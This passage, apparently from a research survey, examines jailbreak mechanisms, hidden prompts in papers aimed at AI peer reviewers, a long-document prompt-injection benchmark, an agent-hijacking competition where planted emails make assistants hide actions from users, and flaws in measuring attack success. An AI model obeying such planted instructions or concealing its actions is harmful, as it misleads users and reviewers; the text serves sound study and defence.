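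This is weak evidence that the loss of attention causes the jailbreak. Removing the attack text removes both its meaning and its effect on attention, so attention and the attack's success would change together even if only the meaning mattered. Results with eight examples are also weak evidence about prompts with hundreds.

Slipping and hijacking could describe the same change, since attention weights add up to 1 and any weight the suffix gains must come from other tokens. But if losing attention is enough to stop a refusal, harmless text that draws attention away from the request should work too. Harmless text should do much less if the suffix has to supply something of its own. Shah and colleagues found that random web code had little effect, which favours the second explanation, although they did not measure attention in that test.

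The request must also keep some influence, or the model would have nothing to answer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an attack may fail if attention concentrates so heavily on the attack text that the model misses the harmful intent. In a successful suffix attack, the answer's tokens can still draw on the request directly, even when the request contributes almost nothing at the template tokens. This may explain how a model can overlook a request when deciding whether to refuse and still answer it.

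### Images that draw attention away from instructions

Many models also accept images, which they convert into internal representations that sit in the prompt alongside the text. An attacker can change an image in small steps, so gradients are easier to use on images than on text. In *Seeing No Evil*, Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) used white-box access to make small changes to an image that drew attention towards the image and away from the start of the prompt, which holds template tokens and any system instructions.

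On Qwen-VL, the attack succeeded on 94.4% of the 520 harmful requests in the public AdvBench set, compared with 68.8% for a similar attack that ignored attention. The answer's attention to the start of the prompt fell by about 80%, while its attention to the image roughly quadrupled. The paper calls this "safety blindness", meaning that the model fails to retrieve its safety instructions rather than overriding them.

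The term overstates the evidence. Most of the results come from Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5, whose prompts don't begin with explicit safety instructions. The models stopped attending mostly to formatting, which may cue a trained model to behave as an assistant but contains no rules.

In component tests on LLaVA-1.5, an attack that ignored attention succeeded in 60.4% of cases on average. Reducing attention to the start of the prompt alone raised this to 69.6%, increasing attention to the image alone raised it only to 61.0%, and doing both raised it to 80.9%. The attack therefore worked best when attention shifted from the start of the prompt to the image, which the attacker controlled, much as with a suffix. Controlling attention strengthens the attack but isn't essential, since the attack worked fairly often without it.

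The search rewards both the change in attention and attack success, so the fact that they change together doesn't confirm that attention plays a causal role, although the paper treats it as confirmation. Restoring attention to the start of the prompt while leaving the image unchanged is a better test, and it made most of the attacks fail. The models are several years old. Images prepared on Qwen-VL also worked on GPT-4o in 52.0% of cases and on Claude 3.5 in 39.6%, but those are not current models either.

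### Cause or symptom?

A model that is about to comply may distribute its attention differently from one that is about to refuse, even if attention does not affect the decision. Testing whether attention causes compliance therefore requires changing the attention itself.

Srivastava and Panda identified the attention heads in three open models that give the most attention to the system instructions while the model is answering, on the assumption that these heads carry the instructions' influence. When they switched off up to 20 of these heads, at most one of each model's 39 to 50 refusals turned into compliance. They then added a few tokens chosen to draw attention away from the instructions in the layers where such heads were most important. This turned 72 of 200 answers into compliance on Mistral-7B, 60 on Llama-3-8B and 2 on Gemma-2-9B. Their explanation is that the rest of the model can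 make up for a missing head, but not for one that passes on the wrong information.

The two interventions are not equivalent. The attack targeted three whole layers, which contain 96 heads in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, while the other test switched off only 20 heads. The added tokens could also affect the answer in other ways. An answer counted as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so these figures are closer to non-refusal rates than to the success rates a judge would report after reading the answers.

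In Gemma-2-9B, attention to the instructions fell by 45.8% on average in the targeted layers, yet the attack almost never worked. This is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that the attack works by reducing attention to the instructions. Srivastava and Panda suggest that Gemma spreads this attention over more layers, so enough of it remains elsewhere, but with only three models to compare, this is only a guess.

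Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, instead chose heads by how much each one adds to the model's refusal signal. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, they compared plain harmful requests, which the models refused, with successful attacks on the same requests. The attacks included GCG, AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking. Some heads in early layers supported refusal for the plain requests, but the attack text stopped them from doing so. Other heads, in the middle layers, continued to signal harm even when the model complied.

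Suppressing just eight of the early heads made the models comply with over 95% of plain harmful requests that they had previously refused every time. This is strong evidence that suppressing these heads is enough to stop a refusal. Yin and colleagues add that real attacks may also work in other ways.

Eight heads were decisive in this study, while 20 made almost no difference in the other. Both studies used Llama-3-8B, so the difference is more likely to come from how the heads were selected than from the model. If so, a head's attention to the system instructions is a poor guide to its role in refusal. An average over all the heads, like the one in *Attention Slipping*, could also hide a change in the few that matter. For this reason, *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) patches one head at a time. It copies the head's activation from a successful jailbreak into a run where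 the model refuses, and measures how much the next-token probabilities change.

The surviving harm signal can be compatible with Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that the request's contribution almost disappears, despite the apparent conflict. The middle-layer heads responded even more strongly to the attack text than to the request, so part of the signal may come from the attack itself. Wherever the signal comes from, a model can comply while its internal state still indicates that something is harmful.

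### Changing what a word means

Some attacks change how a model represents a word without any obvious competition for attention. Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, used prompts in which an everyday word repeatedly replaces a dangerous one. The model infers the new meaning from the surrounding sentences, as a person would with a code word. The final request then looks harmless, but the model answers the dangerous version.

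The researchers tracked the word's internal representation in Llama-3-8B by copying it from each layer into a separate prompt that makes the model repeat a word. Across 29 successful attacks, the model mostly produced the everyday word when given representations from early layers and the dangerous word when given those from later layers. The everyday meaning still prevailed at layer 12, where earlier work found the refusal direction to be most effective.

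Yona and colleagues offer two explanations. In one, the model checks for harm before the new meaning has formed, so the check finds nothing. In the other, the word carries both meanings, with enough of the dangerous one to produce an answer but too little to trigger a refusal.

The results on the Gemma 3 models fit the mixture better. On the largest model, a single sentence was often enough for the attack to work, and adding more sentences made refusals more common. If the check always came too early, more sentences should not help the model refuse unless they also made the new meaning form earlier. Comparing the word's representation in successful and refused attempts could settle this, but the layer-by-layer averages include only successful attempts.

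Llama-3.3-70B scored about 75% with a single sentence, versus 28% when asked directly. GPT-4o scored 31%, o1 15% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16%. These are average grades for how specific and convincing the answers were, with refusals graded 0, so they are not success rates. The smallest Gemma models resisted mostly because they failed to understand the substitution. Yona and colleagues presented the work at the ACL conference in July 2026, but all of these models are older.

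Attention must still carry the new meaning from the sentences to the word, as it ordinarily does when a model reads a pronoun or a technical term that the text has just defined. The attack doesn't need one string to dominate the template tokens, so reducing the influence of a dominant string might do little to stop it. Yona and colleagues did not measure whether any string dominated those tokens.

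## What happens when a hostile instruction sits inside a long document?

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers on the preprint server arXiv contained instructions in white or tiny type telling AI models to review them favourably. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, the journal *Nature* then independently found 18 such papers, by authors claiming affiliation with 44 institutions in 11 countries. A reviewer who gave such a paper to a chatbot would be the victim of a prompt injection.

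Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18 papers with hidden prompts and sorted the prompts by purpose. Ten were instructions to give a positive review, three were instructions to recommend acceptance, and two were instructions to do both. The other three listed which strengths the review should praise and which trivial weaknesses it could mention. Lin searched for phrases like those in the news reports, so the search may have missed prompts with different wording.

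One author defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who use AI. Lin objects that a neutral instruction would catch them just as well, whereas all of these instructions favoured the author. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) similarly treats a hidden prompt as misconduct if it seeks a favourable review, but accepts one that detects AI-written reviews, according to its *Publication Ethics* page. ICML's organisers found a handful of prompts seeking favourable reviews in papers accepted for 2025, but did not revoke the acceptances because the conference was about a week away.

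*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that ICML hid an instruction in every paper submitted to its 2026 conference. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. This exposed 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use a language model, and ICML rejected 497 papers as a result. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. This is good evidence that a line or two hidden in a long paper can affect the finished review in real use. Changing a model's verdict may be harder, though, because a model can include two harmless phrases and still do what the user asked.

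The NeurIPS conference tried the same method in 2026. One reviewer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden prompt, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

### Do hidden instructions change the verdict?

Early tests seemed to disagree. *Publish to Perish* (2025) added a hidden prompt similar to real ones to two rejected papers and had GPT-4o review each five times. One paper's average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7, and the other's stayed at 8. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that very simple instructions could raise acceptance to 100%. However, many of the models already accepted more than 95% of papers without an instruction, so an attack had little room to raise the rate.

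In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), general instructions raised ratings only modestly. An instruction to give a perfect 10 was a clearer test, because neither GPT-5-mini nor GPT-4o-mini gave any paper a 10 without it. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini gave a 10 in 30% of its reviews and GPT-4o-mini in nearly 57%.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models on 898 papers. They put a blunt instruction at the top of each paper, in a font that displayed it to human readers as harmless text. Because the models tended to rate papers generously, the researchers counted only papers that a model had rated below 8 out of 10 without the attack. Gemini-3-Flash raised its rating for about three quarters of these papers, while GPT-5.4 did so for only 9.5%.

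The gap is large, but the two models gave low ratings to different sets of papers. GPT-5.4 is much stricter and had rated 88% to 97% of all papers below 8, depending on the conference, compared with 13% to 44% for Gemini-3-Flash. The experiment also had no control with a harmless hidden sentence, so some of GPT-5.4's higher ratings could be ordinary variation.

### LongPIBench

Paper review is also one of the four tasks in LongPIBench, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in August 2026. The others are résumé screening, code review and email summary. Each task has 100 synthetic documents, which GPT-5 wrote section by section, and a set of real ones, such as rejected conference submissions and emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. The documents range from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens.

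The attacker's goals are things a real attacker might want. The main ones are a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 for the paper, a "qualified" verdict for the candidate, approval of the code change, and a link of the attacker's choosing in the email summary. Liu and colleagues compared a plain one-sentence instruction with a false claim of authority, in which the planted text pretends to come from, say, the conference organisers or a senior engineer. These are the success rates on the synthetic documents, without any defence:

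| Model and task | No attack | Plain instruction | False authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, paper review | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, résumé screening | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, email summary | 0% | 21% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code review | 13% | 34% | 87% |
| GPT-4.1, paper review | 1% | 59% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1, résumé screening | 5% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1, email summary | 0% | 0% | 68% |
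| GPT-4.1, code review | 27% | 30% | 86% |

With 100 documents per task, the uncertainty can be almost 10 percentage points either way. GPT-4.1 approved 27% of the code changes without an attack, so the 30% it approved under the plain instruction is no evidence that the instruction had any effect.

False authority worked much better than the plain instruction wherever there was room for improvement, but it isn't clear that the authority itself made the difference. The paper-review version is a full paragraph that also praises the work, answers likely objections, threatens that a low score will invalidate the review, and repeats the demand. A fair test would remove only the claim about who wrote the paragraph.

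Newer models are still vulnerable. Averaged over the four tasks, false authority succeeded in 61% of cases on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 8% and 10% without an attack. The averages for the older GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B were 83% and 98%, so there is some sign of progress at OpenAI but none at Qwen. GPT-5.6's 61% is also a reason for caution about GPT-5.4's resistance in the peer-review study by Li and colleagues, which used a blunt instruction. A model that ignores such an instruction may still be misled by a plausible message that appears to come from the organisers.

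Attackers gained little from access to the model's weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues used GCG, the search method behind many adversarial suffixes, to find a reusable string that makes the model follow the planted instruction. The string succeeded in 71% of email summaries and 87% of code reviews, almost exactly the same rates as false authority. A separate search for each document raised these rates to 81% and 92%. An attacker who can write a convincing paragraph can therefore achieve most of this success without a search.

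On the real documents, false authority succeeded every time in paper review, email summary and code review, but in only 42% of résumé screenings. Liu and colleagues say the real and synthetic results closely match, but the résumé results do not. Perhaps the real candidates were less suitable for the job, since the model rated none of them qualified without an attack.

### Where the instruction sits

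Dilution should make a planted instruction weaker as the document around it grows. There is no sign of this in the undefended results, where success remained above 90% whether the model received only a paper's abstract or the full text. The instruction's position did make a difference on some tasks. With false authority on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rates were:

| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
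| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Résumé screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

The effect is large in code review, small in paper review and within the uncertainty in email summary. Résumé screening can't show an effect, because the attack always worked. Li and colleagues found something similar on Gemini-3-Flash, where an instruction at the bottom of a paper raised 91% of the low ratings from one conference, compared with 73% in their main experiment, which put the instruction at the top.

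In LongPIBench, hostile instructions in the middle of a document worked about as well as those at the end, although models often overlook facts and maths problems placed in the middle. A command may stand out from ordinary prose more than another fact would. Position is also confounded with the kind of text around the instruction. In the email task, for example, the "middle" was inside an attachment.

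These results look like the opposite of those from Shah and colleagues, who found that harmful requests placed in harmless filler worked best at the start of the prompt. Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a difference between models can't explain this. The results differ because the attacker's text has to overcome different obstacles in the two attacks.

In the attack by Shah and colleagues, the harmful request is the user's task, so it competes with no other instruction and only has to get past the model's safety training. An instruction planted in a document rarely has to get past safety training, but it competes with the user's actual task, which LongPIBench places before the document. Liu and colleagues suggest that the user's task is less likely to override a planted instruction that appears later in the document.

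Both results would follow if text close to the answer has more influence. The model would then be more likely to recognise and refuse a harmful request placed there, and more likely to obey a planted instruction. Shah and colleagues instead explain their result by proposing that models attend more to the start and give less priority to late instructions. That explanation doesn't fit the result for planted instructions, which should then also do worse at the end.

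In an informal test, Lin observed that hidden prompts did not change the output when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. This fits the idea that hidden prompts compete with the user's task, and it suggests that a specific request is harder to displace than a general one.

Planting an instruction that the model would normally refuse could separate the two explanations. If closeness to the answer increases influence, moving such an instruction towards the end should make the model notice it more but also refuse it more. Neither study tried this. Liu and colleagues did not measure attention or internal states, and they say their results do not identify a mechanism. *MINE* (2026) introduces another benchmark that might help to isolate the effect of length, with 694 short question-answering passages and a version of each expanded to about 4,000 words.

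### Planted instructions and agents

In LongPIBench, the model reads one fixed document and gives one answer, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. A hijacked agent can do more damage than a model that writes a bad review, because the agent can send messages, change files or buy things.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest body of evidence on agents, which comes from a public competition run with several AI companies and the UK and US government AI institutes. In it, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Each contestant controlled one piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

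To succeed, the attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any trace of it out of the final answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and another model judged its answer.

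Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tool-calling agents were the easiest to attack, at 4.8% overall, followed by computer-use agents at 3.1% and coding agents at 2.5%.

These rates are far below LongPIBench's, but they do not show that agents are safer. The competition counted every attempt, including beginners' failures and early drafts, whereas Liu and colleagues used attacks they already expected to work. The concealment rule also lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those passed the check on the final answer. The rates are higher when counted by scenario, with at least one attack working on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them.

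Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn, because contestants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know this much. But the rates are averages over people of very different skill, so the most skilled could exceed them, and a real attacker may not care about concealment.

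One attack template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. The most successful general strategy was to imitate the model's own reasoning, as one would expect from Ye and colleagues' results on role markers. But most of the models had reasoning switched off, so this strategy may work less well on models that write their own reasoning.

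Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, while none of those that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. A test that reuses attacks found on a weak model can make a strong one look safer than it is. The replay also included the newer Gemini 3 Pro, on which 16% of the attacks worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Greater general ability does not seem enough to explain such differences, since the correlation between the models' scores on a hard science test and their vulnerability was weak and not statistically significant.

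The competition did not vary how much text surrounded the planted instruction, so it can't show whether a longer history makes an agent easier to hijack. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split instructions across a long context and found that agents often put the pieces together and acted on them.

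## How are attack success rates measured, and which comparisons are fair?

In the agent competition, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5% when counted by attempt and 35% when counted by scenario. Researchers publish both kinds of figure as attack success rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that jailbreak rates are usually calculated over goals, although the name suggests attacks. A goal is normally one harmful request, so making more attempts per request raises the rate.

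### What counts as a success

The crudest measure is the non-refusal rate. Shah and colleagues calculate it by checking whether each response begins with a phrase from a fixed list of refusals. Any response that doesn't is counted as a non-refusal, even if it is evasive, is gibberish or answers a different question. Their attack success rate counts only answers that fulfil the request. If a model refuses 40 of 100 requests, gives useless answers to 30 and fulfils 30, the non-refusal rate is 60% and the attack success rate is 30%.

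Graded measures are meant to capture the cases in between. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people rate responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 and above as harmful. A 3 meant the model gave some relevant information with significant caveats or gaps, so raising the threshold to 4 would lower every success rate. The raters assessed whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work. Average grades are also ambiguous, since an average of 0.3 out of 1 could mean that 30% of answers were perfect and the rest scored 0, or that every answer was weak.

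Anil and colleagues' many-shot power law uses negative log-likelihood, a measure of how improbable a response is. Calculating it requires no judge, but it does require access to the model's token probabilities. Kim and colleagues reported success rates instead, which is another reason their curves may differ in shape from Anil and colleagues' curves.

A suffix's universality, the share of requests it works on, can differ greatly from the attack's success rate. An attacker who finds a separate suffix for each of 100 requests has a success rate of 100%, but if each suffix works only on its own request, each has a universality of 1%. Success rate matters to an attacker who can run a new search every time, while universality matters to one who wants to share a suffix with others.

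### How often are judges wrong?

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Precision is the share of the judge's flagged responses that people also consider harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. On any one set of responses,

$$\frac{\text{reported success rate}}{\text{true success rate}}=\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier trained as a judge had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it would report about 117 successes for every 100 real ones. Three general chat models acting as judges had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The one with the lowest recall would report at most 7 successes for every 100 real ones.

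A judge's precision on one set of responses also doesn't carry over to another, because it depends on how common real successes are. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) used two judges to score the same responses to harmful requests with random noise added. Granite Guardian, a small safety model, flagged 4.4% of them, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. In a blind human audit of 500 responses, people agreed with 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. Granite wrongly flagged about 4% of all responses, which would hardly matter if half of the attacks succeeded, but successes here were so rare that the false flags outnumbered them.

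A common correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision. This would lower the two judges' rates to about 0.6% and 0.2%, much closer together in absolute terms. But this correction only removes false alarms, and the judges also missed successful attacks. The audit found that 3% of the responses both judges had marked harmless were harmful (uncertainty range 1% to 9%). Since both judges marked more than 95% of all responses harmless, the missed successes probably outnumber the confirmed ones several times over.

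*A Coin Flip for Safety* has the largest set of human labels, 6,642. The researchers ran StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, on the outputs of five attack methods (including plain requests), then had people label only the responses it flagged. The labelers judged 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of the flags were wrong. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are clear.) Four other judges then scored a selection that was half harmful and did only slightly better than chance. On answers to plain requests, for example, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B.

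The title's claim is too broad for this study design. One judge had already flagged every response in the sample, so the sample lacked the obvious refusals that any judge should get right. The other judges probably do much better on a complete set of outputs. But errors on flagged responses matter most, because those responses determine the success rate.

Using several judges helps less than one might hope. In Biroli's audit, people agreed with 88% of the flags that both judges raised, compared with 79% for HarmBench alone. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

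### When errors favour one model or attack

A judge that made the same errors everywhere would distort all the rates in a similar way and often leave their order intact. The more serious problem for comparisons is a judge whose errors depend on the model or the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected rate as

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

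where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the judge's recall (its true positive rate) and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it flags. In their example, an attack truly succeeds half the time on two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. For the first model, its recall is 76% and its false positive rate 16%, which gives a reported rate of 46%. For the second, they are 90% and 30%, and the reported rate is 60%. The second model looks considerably less safe, although the only difference is in how the judge handles its answers.

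Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers who noticed that two of their judges often mistook a type of harmless response from Claude 2.1 for compliance, which rarely happened with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest that unreadable suffixes may lead a confused model to produce harmful-sounding nonsense, and so cause more false positives than attacks in ordinary language. That would inflate the measured success rates of suffix attacks relative to those of attacks that use filler or planted instructions.

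Searches that maximise a judge's score may find prompts that fool the judge instead of prompts that produce harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful response above a harmless one 64% of the time when the attack was ordinary GCG on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 48% of the time when the attack was a version of GCG that optimises against a judge. Chance is 50%. The paper also found that human ratings of harmfulness did not clearly rise as the searches progressed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people rated only flagged responses, and a search could produce many more harmful responses without making the average flagged one more harmful.

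### Which requests, and what happens without an attack?

The choice of requests can affect a success rate as much as the attack does. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests that other researchers had used to compare 17 jailbreaks. Without any attack, models answered 31% to 52% of them, and over 80% in some categories. One request in the adult-content category asked for tips on using dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a developer's policy would forbid. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless, so a high success rate in that category is very weak evidence about safety.

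Kim and colleagues kept only 50 requests, all of which their reference models had refused without an attack. The success rates for those models therefore start at or near zero. The filtered set is also harder than most, so these rates are not comparable with those from an unfiltered set. A model that refused a request during filtering might also answer it later by chance, even if the added text had no effect.

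Judging is less of a problem for prompt injection when a program can check whether the attacker's goal was met, as in LongPIBench. But the model may do what the attacker wants even without an attack. GPT-4o approved 27% of the synthetic code changes with no attack and 34% when the planted text included a false statement that the original task was complete. Reporting this as a 34% success rate would be misleading, because the attack added at most 7 percentage points. If GPT-4o still approved every change it would have approved without the attack, then the attack reversed its verdict on 7 of every 73 changes the model would otherwise have rejected, or just under 10%.

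### Sampling error

Even 7 points may be too generous, because a different set of 100 documents would have given somewhat different rates. If one condition has a success rate of $p_1$ and another $p_2$, each measured on $n$ independent cases, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$(p_2-p_1)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For GPT-4o this gives 7 points plus or minus 13, so the attack may have had no effect.

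Shah and colleagues tested 80 requests. By the same formula, the rise they measured on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 23.7% to 58.8%, is 35 points plus or minus 14, far too large to be sampling noise. The rise on Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 23% to 28.8%, is about 6 points plus or minus 14, so it could be noise. Clearly distinguishing a difference of that size from noise would take roughly 440 requests per condition.

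The formula treats the two conditions as separate samples, but Shah and colleagues used the same requests in both. Comparing results request by request can give a sharper answer, but success rates alone don't show how many requests changed in each direction. If the five or so extra successes on Gemini were the only changes, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result, in either direction, about 6% of the time. If 15 requests changed from failure to success and 10 changed back, the same rise would be almost no evidence of a real difference.

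Repeating an experiment on the same requests does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of requests. Kim and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with the examples in a different order, so their error bars show the variation between orders but leave out the uncertainty from the choice of requests. For a rate near 50% measured on 50 requests, that uncertainty is about 14 points either way.

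### Repeated attempts

An attack with a 5% chance per attempt sounds weak. But if an attacker makes $k$ independent attempts, each with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 5%, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. This formula holds for a single request. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why it fails for the average over a benchmark, where some requests are much harder than others. An average of 5% could mean that every request has a 5% chance, which gives 64% after 20 attempts, or that half of the requests have a 10% chance and half have none, which gives 44%. If 5% of the requests always work and the rest never do, the rate stays at 5% after 20 attempts.

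Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on attacks against Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B with 159 HarmBench requests. Each request followed the formula, but the average success rate usually rose more slowly because a few very hard requests remained after attacks on the others had succeeded. On most of the models, the average followed a power law in the number of attempts, which is different from the law for the number of examples in many-shot jailbreaking. Biroli disputes that the exponent is fixed. In his experiments on small open models, it kept changing as attempts accumulated, so extending a power law from 100 attempts to 10,000 gave poor predictions. A test with a few attempts per request therefore doesn't reliably predict what a persistent attacker could achieve, unless it also records how the chance of success varies between requests.

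An attack can also look better than it is if it gets many attempts and the attack it is compared with gets one. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison on Llama 2 13B in which "generation exploitation", a method that varies the model's sampling settings, had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for GCG. For each request, generation exploitation drew eight answers at each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392. GCG drew one answer. With 392 attempts, a request that works 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

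They then simply repeated the plain request. On Llama 2 7B, with the randomness of the output set very high, at least one of 50 answers counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the evaluation with the dating-app request, the best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%, though the judges were not identical. An attack with 50 attempts therefore needs to beat 50 plain requests before any of its success can be credited to its design. The 83% does not mean that the model was unsafe, because many of the requests were harmless.

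Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, then over 100 attempts it will report at least one false success for 63% of requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in best-of-N jailbreaking, which retries a request with small random changes, up to 10,000 times in this study. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

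### Attacks compared within one study

With so many ways for rates to differ, only studies that use the same models, requests and judge for every attack can say much about which type works better. Shah and colleagues compared their haystack attack, which adds harmless text on the topic of the request, with many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR, in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request in response to the target's answers. The first row gives the rates without an attack:

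| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 23.7% | 23.7% | 58% | 23% |
| PAIR | 22.0% | 34.6% | 41.3% | 15.3% |
| Many-shot | 45.0% | 22.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Haystack | 58.8% | 42.5% | 54.5% | 28.8% |

The ranking changes with the model. The haystack attack came first on three models, but by the formula above, its lead over the runner-up is within sampling noise on all three. Only Gemini has a clear winner, many-shot jailbreaking, which was the worst of the three attacks on Mistral by a wide margin. On Mistral, every attack did worse than asking directly (first row), and PAIR did no better than a direct request on Llama or Gemini.

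PAIR may also have been at a disadvantage, because Shah and colleagues used each target model as its own attacker. A small model therefore had to write the jailbreaks used against it. A stronger attacker model might have raised PAIR's success rates, but it would have cost more to run.

Cost is the subject of their other comparison. They gave the attacker a budget of $B$ tokens for the target model to process and allowed

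$$N=\frac{B}{100+L}$$

attempts, where 100 is the typical length of a request and $L$ is the length of the added text. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, an attacker could make 100 plain attempts or about nine with 1,000 tokens of text each. The second option was the best they found at that budget. With 50,000 tokens, the best choice was about five attempts with 10,000 tokens each, rather than 500 plain ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that adding text always beats merely trying again.

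The estimates favour long prompts in two ways. First, the budget doesn't count writing the filler, on the grounds that the attacker can do this once, in advance, with a small model. That is reasonable for a request the attacker will use many times, but less so for one used once, since the filler has to match the topic. Second, Shah and colleagues estimated each request's chance of success from 100 runs and put it into the formula for repeated attempts. A request with a 0.5% chance would show no success in 61% of such tests, and the formula would then give it a zero chance over any number of attempts, even though 500 real attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. This underestimates the plain strategy most at large budgets, which allow it hundreds of attempts, and barely affects a strategy with five. Running the 500 plain attempts would show how much of the long prompts'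 advantage remains.

LongPIBench calls automatically optimised instructions a strictly stronger threat than handwritten ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, running a separate GCG search for each document did far better than a combination of older handwritten tricks, which succeeded in only 25% of email summaries and 33% of code reviews. But the search beat another handwritten attack, a false claim of authority, by only 11 points on email summaries and 5 on code reviews. Both leads are within the sampling noise for 100 documents, although the first only just. The result therefore depends on which handwritten attack represents the category. It also depends on the choice of optimised attack, and LongPIBench tested only two versions of GCG and none of the newer search methods.

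Comparisons within a single paper also need checking. In LongPIBench's main results, the false authority attack on Llama-3.1-8B without a defence has a success rate of 70% on email summaries and 87% on code reviews. The defence results should use the same undefended baseline, but they list it as 97% and 94%. Those are the main results for Qwen3-8B, so some figures may be attributed to the wrong model.

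### Why 99% and 59% do not rank two attacks

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* reports a 99% success rate for its puzzle attack, and the best result for the haystack attack is 59%. These figures don't establish that long reasoning is the more dangerous weakness, because they come from different models. The 99% is for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 59% is for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the haystack rate alone varies by 30 points between models. The puzzle attack also used 100 requests, while the haystack attack used 80. Each puzzle prompt was revised repeatedly, whereas the haystack prompt followed a fixed recipe, and this difference could also explain some of the 40-point gap.

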